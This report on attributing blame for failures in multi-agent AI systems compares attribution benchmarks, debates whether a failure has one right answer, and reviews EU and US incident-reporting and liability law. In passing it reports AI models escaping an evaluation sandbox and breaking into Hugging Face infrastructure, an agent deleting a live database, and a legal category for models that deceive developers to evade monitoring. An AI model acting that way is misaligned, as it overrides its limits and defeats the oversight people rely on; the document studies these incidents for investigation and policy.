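Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. In the festival example, such a log wouldn't show whether the Checker received the report's title. If the Checker didn't receive it, the fault lies with whatever assembled its input.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the outputs alone. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures of three agent systems. Its traces include each agent's full input, tools and settings, as well as the system's design. Researchers can also rerun the systems.

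| What the method can use | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs, no system details | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and system details, no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Full traces raise step accuracy from about 17% to 30%, a relative increase that the paper reports as 76%. Inputs matter more than system details. Rerunning the system adds only three percentage points, perhaps because the method tested just a few candidate steps, one at a time. These figures assume that the method is given the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy falls to 26% with the full trace and 28% with reruns.

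Early mistakes are the hardest to find in at least one system, Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team. Step accuracy there was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search based on it fails twenty steps later. Low accuracy on early errors is a problem because the task is to find the earliest decisive mistake.

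Scores on TraceElephant and Who&When aren't strictly comparable, because the two benchmarks define the correct answer differently. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they blame the step where that agent misses it. In the festival trace, the correct answer is step 2 and the Searcher under Who&When's definition, but step 4 and the Checker under TraceElephant's.

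### High scores on planted errors

By late 2026, the highest scores came from much larger collections of planted errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, introduce an error at one step and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep a run only if the error changes the outcome from success to failure, so the label has a causal basis and doesn't depend on expert opinion.

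Scores on these planted errors can be far higher than the 30% on TraceElephant. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained small models on runs of one text-game agent from *Who&When Pro*, and the models found the exact step at least 99.7% of the time. The two figures probably don't measure the same ability, so the higher one doesn't necessarily show a major advance.

Xu and Gao also trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without comparing it with any other step. It therefore can't compare the year in the question with the year of the report, which is necessary to recognize the Searcher's mistake as a mistake. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of the text-game agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another system. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole trace, scored 58.8% on the text game.

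In the text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs because of how the benchmark resumed them. Anyone who noticed this could find the error without reading the reasoning. The small models had learned to rely on this pattern. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the small models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while general-purpose models without this training lost at most nine.

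Some of the metadata in *Who&When Pro* also revealed where the errors were, so *BLADE* (2026) had to remove it before testing on the benchmark. *RecordRoute* (2026) learns to rank the entries in a trace by the words and characters they contain. It uses *Who&When Pro* to analyse its own components, but uses natural failures from other benchmarks to test how well it locates errors.

The AFTraj benchmark contains both planted and natural errors, which allows a direct comparison between the two. Methods receive the run one turn at a time and have to flag the first faulty turn when they reach it.

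| Method | Natural failures (55) | Planted errors (108) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 20% | 66% | 50% |
| Classifier using Qwen3-8B's internal states | 31% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 48% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 64% | 61% |

The method with the best total score is much worse than GPT-4.1 on natural failures. Planted errors make up 66% of the test, and if they made up less than 63%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would rank first instead. Xu and Gao caution that the kind of task may explain some of the gap, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other agent tasks.

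The column for natural failures is the most relevant to real incidents. The best result there, 55%, is clearly higher than the 2025 scores, though AFTraj's runs differ from those in Who&When, and 55 failures is a small sample. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may well do better.

### Whether a failure has one right answer

All of these scores depend on the label being correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several defensible attributions. In the festival example, one expert could blame step 1, saying that the Planner should have repeated the year when it passed on the request. Another could reply that the Searcher had the user's question and should have read it.

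Three paid experts read 289 failed runs and marked every step that helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, two agreed on 27.8%, and just one expert marked the remaining 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will see different mistakes in the same run than one who thinks starting with code was fine.

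On this view, a benchmark with one label per failure marks good answers as wrong, and the low scores of 2025 reflect the benchmark more than the models' ability. Instead, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and compare this with a ranking from several runs of a model. A perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combinations of models from different developers scored higher.

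The 16.2% is weaker evidence against single labels than it looks, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Two people may disagree about minor mistakes while agreeing about the one that made the task fail. When annotators look for a single critical step, they often agree well. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failures. Their agreement, on a version of the kappa scale for more than two raters, was 0.91 for customer service tasks and 0.67 for long software tasks. First-round agreement on steps in TraceElephant was 0.64 on a similar scale.

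So the objection seems right for open-ended work, but much less so for tasks with firm rules. People who build single-label benchmarks have partly accepted it too. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in *Who&When Pro* have more than one acceptable answer.

A developer still has to choose which mistake to fix first. A list of five plausible mistakes doesn't help with that choice, while identifying the decisive error at least gives the developer a change that should have been enough to prevent the failure. In and colleagues accept the need to prioritize, since they recommend repairing the steps with the most agreement first.

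But the best place to start repairs may not be the earliest cause. If the Searcher often opens the wrong report, teaching the Checker to compare years might prevent more failures than correcting this one search. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges this and credits any diagnosis that leads to an effective repair. *DoVer* (2025) also avoids disputes over labels. It tests each suspected cause by changing the agent's instructions or plan at that point and checking whether the run improves.

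Identifying one failing agent or step is enough for debugging if the repair works, but it is a poor basis for deciding who was responsible. A record that named only the Searcher would be accurate under Who&When's definition but would omit the Checker's failure to do its job.

### Why incidents in the field are harder

The benchmarks include runs because they failed at their task, not because they caused harm. A run counts as a failure if the final answer is wrong or the code doesn't pass its tests. An agent that fixes a bug but deletes a customer's files might count as a success, so its trace would never enter the collection. Researchers could redefine Ω so that 0 means "caused harm", but they would need examples labeled that way, and they couldn't infer from the published scores how well existing methods would do.

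A benchmark also supplies the trace, whereas investigators of real incidents often have only part of it. TraceElephant's results suggest that a partial trace makes the failing step much harder to identify, since removing the inputs and system details cut step accuracy almost in half. Even a log that looks complete may show only symptoms. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether the visible trace contains enough information to distinguish the origin of a fault from the later steps where it becomes noticeable.

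Reruns are also harder. A question about a festival can be rerun a hundred times without consequences, but an agent that deleted a live database can safely repeat its actions only in a copy of the whole environment, including the data, the access rights and the responses of every service it contacted. An exact copy is hard to make because websites change and emails from the original run will not arrive again. If the copy differs from the original in a way nobody noticed, a rerun may succeed mainly because of that difference rather than the correction.

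In these benchmarks, every step belongs to an agent or another part of the system under test, so a method can only blame something inside that system. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) began with 100 failures and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. That is reasonable in a study of agents, but an incident investigator would need to keep those 12. In the PocketOS deletion, the candidates for blame included an overly broad access token, a hosting company's lack of a delay and the people who set up the system. A method trained on Who&When would probably pick the step at which the agent decided to delete the volume, and it could not identify the token as the cause.

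Adding people and outside services to the list of candidates wouldn't be enough, because the rule selects the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. Somebody created the token before the agent ran, and a narrower token would have prevented the deletion, so under the rule that person would be responsible instead of the agent. If the investigator looked further back, the decisive error might be the hosting company's token design. In a benchmark, the search stops at the first step of the run, but an investigator has to decide how far back to look.

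## Would new reporting laws and better records settle the question?

Better records could settle many disputes about which part of a system failed, but the new reporting laws mostly won't. Under these laws, companies report whether an AI system or model led to a harm, which they can do without separating the learned component from the code around it. The broadest law, the EU's AI Act, leaves most reports about medical devices and cars to older rules. Investigators need logs more than reports, but the EU has postponed its rules on keeping logs until at least December 2027.

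### How strong the link must be

The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or rank emergency calls, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. Under *Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must report once it has established a "causal link" or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone died, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within ten days of learning of the incident. The threshold is therefore low, much like the FDA's "may have caused or contributed".

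The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test for the causal link. The link exists if, without the incident or malfunction, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred. That phrase broadens the test. Suppose a camera network and a planning rule both delay a car's braking, and repairing either one would reduce the speed of the collision from 54 to 24 km/h without preventing it. Each delay is then a but-for cause of the injuries in their concrete form, though not of the collision itself. Counting effects on severity is sensible, but if the harm is described in enough detail, almost anything the system did would be a cause.

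The draft narrows the duty again by excluding incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. This exclusion is hard to combine with a but-for test. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack a low priority, and the dispatcher skips the transcript they were supposed to read. The ambulance would have arrived in time if either had done better, so both count as causes under the test. The provider could report the death because the ranking was wrong, or decline to report it because the dispatcher's mistake was unexpected. Since the provider decides first, it has an incentive to call the user's mistake unexpected.

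The American laws cover much rarer events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. California followed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They must also report a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.

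SB 53's remaining category does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is the category closest to component error because it concerns what the model did rather than what happened afterwards. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

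| Law | Who reports | Required link | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Directly or indirectly leads to" harm | 15 days, ten for a death, two for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk, or loss of control "causing" death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
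| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as California's | 72 hours |

Neither state law would have required a report on the TruDi operations, the deleted PocketOS database or the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*. TruDi is not a frontier model, and the other two incidents injured nobody.

### What the EU's duty leaves out

Article 73 adds little for the products with the longest history of incident reporting. Under it, providers of AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, need to report only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. If the device fails to detect a bleed and the patient dies, the incident is reported under the EU's medical device rules instead. The Commission's draft nevertheless uses an incorrect analysis of a medical image as its first example of indirect causation. AI built into cars and aircraft is outside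 the reporting duty.

The EU has since added machinery to that group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, leaves the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Keeping each product under one set of rules avoids duplicate reports, but most reports of physical harm will still go to the older reporting systems, with their older forms.

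It is also unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, therefore treats the reporting duty as already applying to AI in those regulated products.

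Another part of the omnibus supports the second reading, that no provider has a duty to report today. It says that the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date, December 2027, only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Every high-risk system now on sale falls into this group. The second reading seems stronger, because it is hard to have duties as the provider of a high-risk system before the rules that define one apply. It would also let companies keep selling an unchanged system indefinitely without reporting, unless the system is meant for public authorities, in which case the provider must comply by August 2030. Many AI products change often, so they may not keep this exemption for long.

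The guidance that might have resolved such doubts was late. The Act set a deadline of August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish its draft until that September. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

Providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, such as the models behind most AI agents, have a separate duty. They must report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission adopted a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models, so providers have to rely on a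 code of practice to work out what counts.

The duty has already been tested in one prominent case. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

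The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises its questions, which cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The questions are reasonable for a regulator deciding whether a company manages its risks well, but the answers may not show whether a model, a misconfigured test environment or a missing alarm let an incident happen.

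### When a court may presume the cause

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sometimes lets an injured person win without proving the cause. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the first judgments under the new directive are probably years away.

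The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A component can be intangible, and if it makes the finished product defective, its maker can be liable along with the product's maker. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects it introduces after the sale through updates under its control.

The injured person normally has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A court must presume some of these in certain cases, but the company can try to rebut the presumption.

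| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose relevant evidence when ordered to | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

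In the invented crash with the late camera network and the slow planning code, the pedestrian could sue the carmaker over the car as a whole without knowing which of the two was late. If another company had supplied a defective network, she could claim the full amount from either company, and the driver's inattention would not reduce what they owed her. The two companies could then argue about whose part had failed. They might well settle privately, in which case the public would never learn the answer.

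This presumption is fair to the pedestrian, who can't inspect the software, but it only lets a court decide who pays when evidence of the cause is missing. An editor would therefore be wrong to record such a judgment as proof that AI caused a crash. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and damage to data counts only if they don't use the data for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have used it to recover its losses.

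The presumptions also affect whether companies keep records. A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has, which may give companies a reason not to keep logs. The directive's preamble partly addresses this. It explains that if the law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, the court may treat this as a breach of a safety rule and presume a defect. But this applies only where a law requires logs, and the omnibus postponed the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems. For another year or more, a company may therefore face less legal risk if its logs are poor than if they are good.

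### Seven records and one false negative

In the HeartFlow report in the FDA's database, the company blamed a human analyst for a false negative. HeartFlow's software uses a learned component to trace the arteries, then a physics simulation to calculate blood flow from the tracing. The analyst may have been correcting that tracing, so the learned component could have made the original mistake. Each record in the table would supply a detail missing from the public report.

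| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which tracing model and simulation code produced the result? |
| Configuration | Which settings and thresholds were in use for this patient? |
| Inputs | Was the CT scan clear enough to show the narrowed artery? |
| Outputs of each part | Was the tracing already wrong before the analyst saw it? |
| Confidence | Did the software mark that stretch of artery as uncertain? |
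| User actions | What did the analyst change, and what did the doctors do with the result? |
| Later updates | Has the product changed since, so that a rerun would test a different system? |

The most useful record is probably the output of each part. If the tracing was right until the analyst changed it, the company's finding was correct and the learned component made no error. If the tracing was wrong from the start, both the model and the analyst made a mistake, and an investigator could feed a corrected tracing into the simulation to see whether the result would have been positive. The confidence score is more useful for judging the analyst than for finding the error, because the analyst had more reason to look closely if the software had flagged a problem.

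Updates can destroy this evidence. Article 73 forbids a provider to investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. Examples in the Commission's draft include software updates to the components involved, changes to log files and overwritten training data. A company that finds a dangerous fault also needs to repair it quickly. It can do so and still preserve the evidence if it saves a working copy of the old version before releasing the new one. Storing that copy costs little compared with the harm a delayed repair could do.

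### Who already collects these records

In medicine, the closest existing proposal is *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026). Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss cases that went badly to learn from them rather than assign blame. The paper adapts this practice to clinical AI. A clinician records the tool, the input, the output, what the user did and the harm or potential harm. Investigators may then add the model version, the deployment setting, audit logs and the origin of the source data.

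The clinician's form also has a field for the "expected safe output", meaning what the system should have produced. None of the seven records above contains this. The field is valuable because it requires the reviewer to state what a better output would have been. The form has no separate fields for confidence scores or later updates.

One of the paper's five illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug that many patients take weekly and that can be dangerous if taken daily. The patient's medication history had not transferred completely, a pill bottle from elsewhere suggested daily doses, and the AI accepted this. The reviewers recorded the incomplete history as the trigger and the AI's failure to recognise the hazard as the mechanism. They recommended pharmacist review and a hand-written check on how often the patient takes the drug. A form with space for only one cause would have left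 out one of the two.

Two clinicians each classified the five cases on four dimensions and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that other hospitals would agree, because the cases were written to illustrate the method and the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

Mui and colleagues also propose a good way to handle missing evidence. A review can go ahead without logs or a version number, but the reviewers must record the gap as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness for the hospital to correct. In the FDA's database, by contrast, a report coded as having insufficient information is usually not pursued further. But the reviews stay inside the hospital unless it chooses to share them, so they won't automatically improve any public database.

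Event data recorders in American vehicles were built to record what the car did, such as its speed, braking and accelerator use, not what its software detected. A 2024 federal rule lengthens the recording before a crash from five seconds to 20. In Tempe, Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so the old standard would have missed the start of the event. Even the new one doesn't require recorders to store the software's changing classifications of the pedestrian, which mattered most.

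The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires another kind of recorder, which stores when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. With this data, they could establish the system's involvement far more precisely than the 30-second window in the US crash reporting order allows. They could have quickly settled whether the driver in Katy, Texas, had overridden his car's software. But they still couldn't tell whether a network had missed a pedestrian or a planning rule had reacted too slowly.

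The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents has 29 criteria, which cover the harm, the setting and the AI system, among other things. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists it among the initiatives that the EU wants to align its own reports with. If many countries used the same criteria, researchers could compare incidents across borders much more easily. But a form like this records what somebody already believes about an incident, so it can't replace the log that would show whether they are right.

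### Independent investigators and their costs

Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own system but must cooperate with the authorities. Several civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament want the EU to develop the capacity to check providers' claims itself. In an open letter described by Uuk, they point out that the most demanding duties for frontier AI depend on what providers declare.

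The omnibus gives the AI Office some of the necessary powers. The office can order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain it, and keep data and documents. It can also inspect the company's premises and appoint outside experts. It has exclusive authority over systems whose model and product come from the same company or group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines, but not over AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A product like Cursor, built by one company on another's model, would normally fall to a national authority, while the AI Office supervised the model. Responsibility for investigating would therefore be most divided in cases like PocketOS, where several companies blame one another.

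Independent investigation is also expensive. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The researchers warned that relying on OpenAI's AI to examine the conduct of OpenAI's AI could weaken their investigation. A flaw in the models could in principle affect both the incident and the analysis of it.

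That sum would be trivial after a disaster but not for routine cases. The OECD's news monitor adds between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day. Investigating them all at $400,000 each would cost between about $1.5 billion and $4.4 billion a year. Most would need much less work than an escape by a frontier model, but any investigating body would still have to choose a small number of cases and rely on companies' records for the rest.

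Privacy is the best argument against mandatory logs. The inputs an investigator needs may include medical scans, private conversations or a company's source code, and a log of every use creates a large new target for thieves. Vehicle recorders limit this problem by saving data permanently only after an event such as an impact, but no such event marks a missed tumour. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but a patient may not discover the tumour until much later. Hospitals could reasonably keep scans and model outputs for longer, since they already store patient records securely, while a chatbot company has a weaker case for storing everyone's conversations.

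Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because an investigator can examine confidential material without publishing it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the omnibus protects business secrets when companies see the AI Office's files. If both the logs and the findings stay secret, the public databases will keep relying on news stories. To avoid this, a regulator could publish its conclusion about each component and withhold the code and data behind it.

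### What aviation has tried

Aviation has dealt with all of these objections, and its experience mostly supports independent investigation. International rules make prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and exclude blame. To reduce the fear of liability, US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but courts may use the facts its investigators collect. This seems a good model for AI incidents, because injured people can still get evidence and companies have less reason to dispute the wording of the conclusions.

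The United States also protects people who report problems before an accident. Since 1976, pilots and others have sent confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can tell from the totals how common a problem is, but the reports reveal hazards that might otherwise have gone unmentioned. A similar channel could suit engineers who know about a model's near misses but fear exposing their employer to a lawsuit.

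Mandatory recorders do not always preserve the evidence investigators need. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone secured it. The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders years earlier, and Congress required them later in 2024. Privacy concerns have also limited what aircraft record. Pilots' unions have successfully resisted cockpit cameras for over two decades, even though the NTSB is not allowed to release cockpit audio.

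Flying has become much safer since these practices began, but engines, navigation and pilot training have also improved, so the accident rate can't show how much investigation contributed. Aviation investigators also have an easier task, because airliners seldom crash, everyone notices when one does, and they can spend a year on each case. The practice that would transfer best to AI is probably securing the recordings before discussing the cause.
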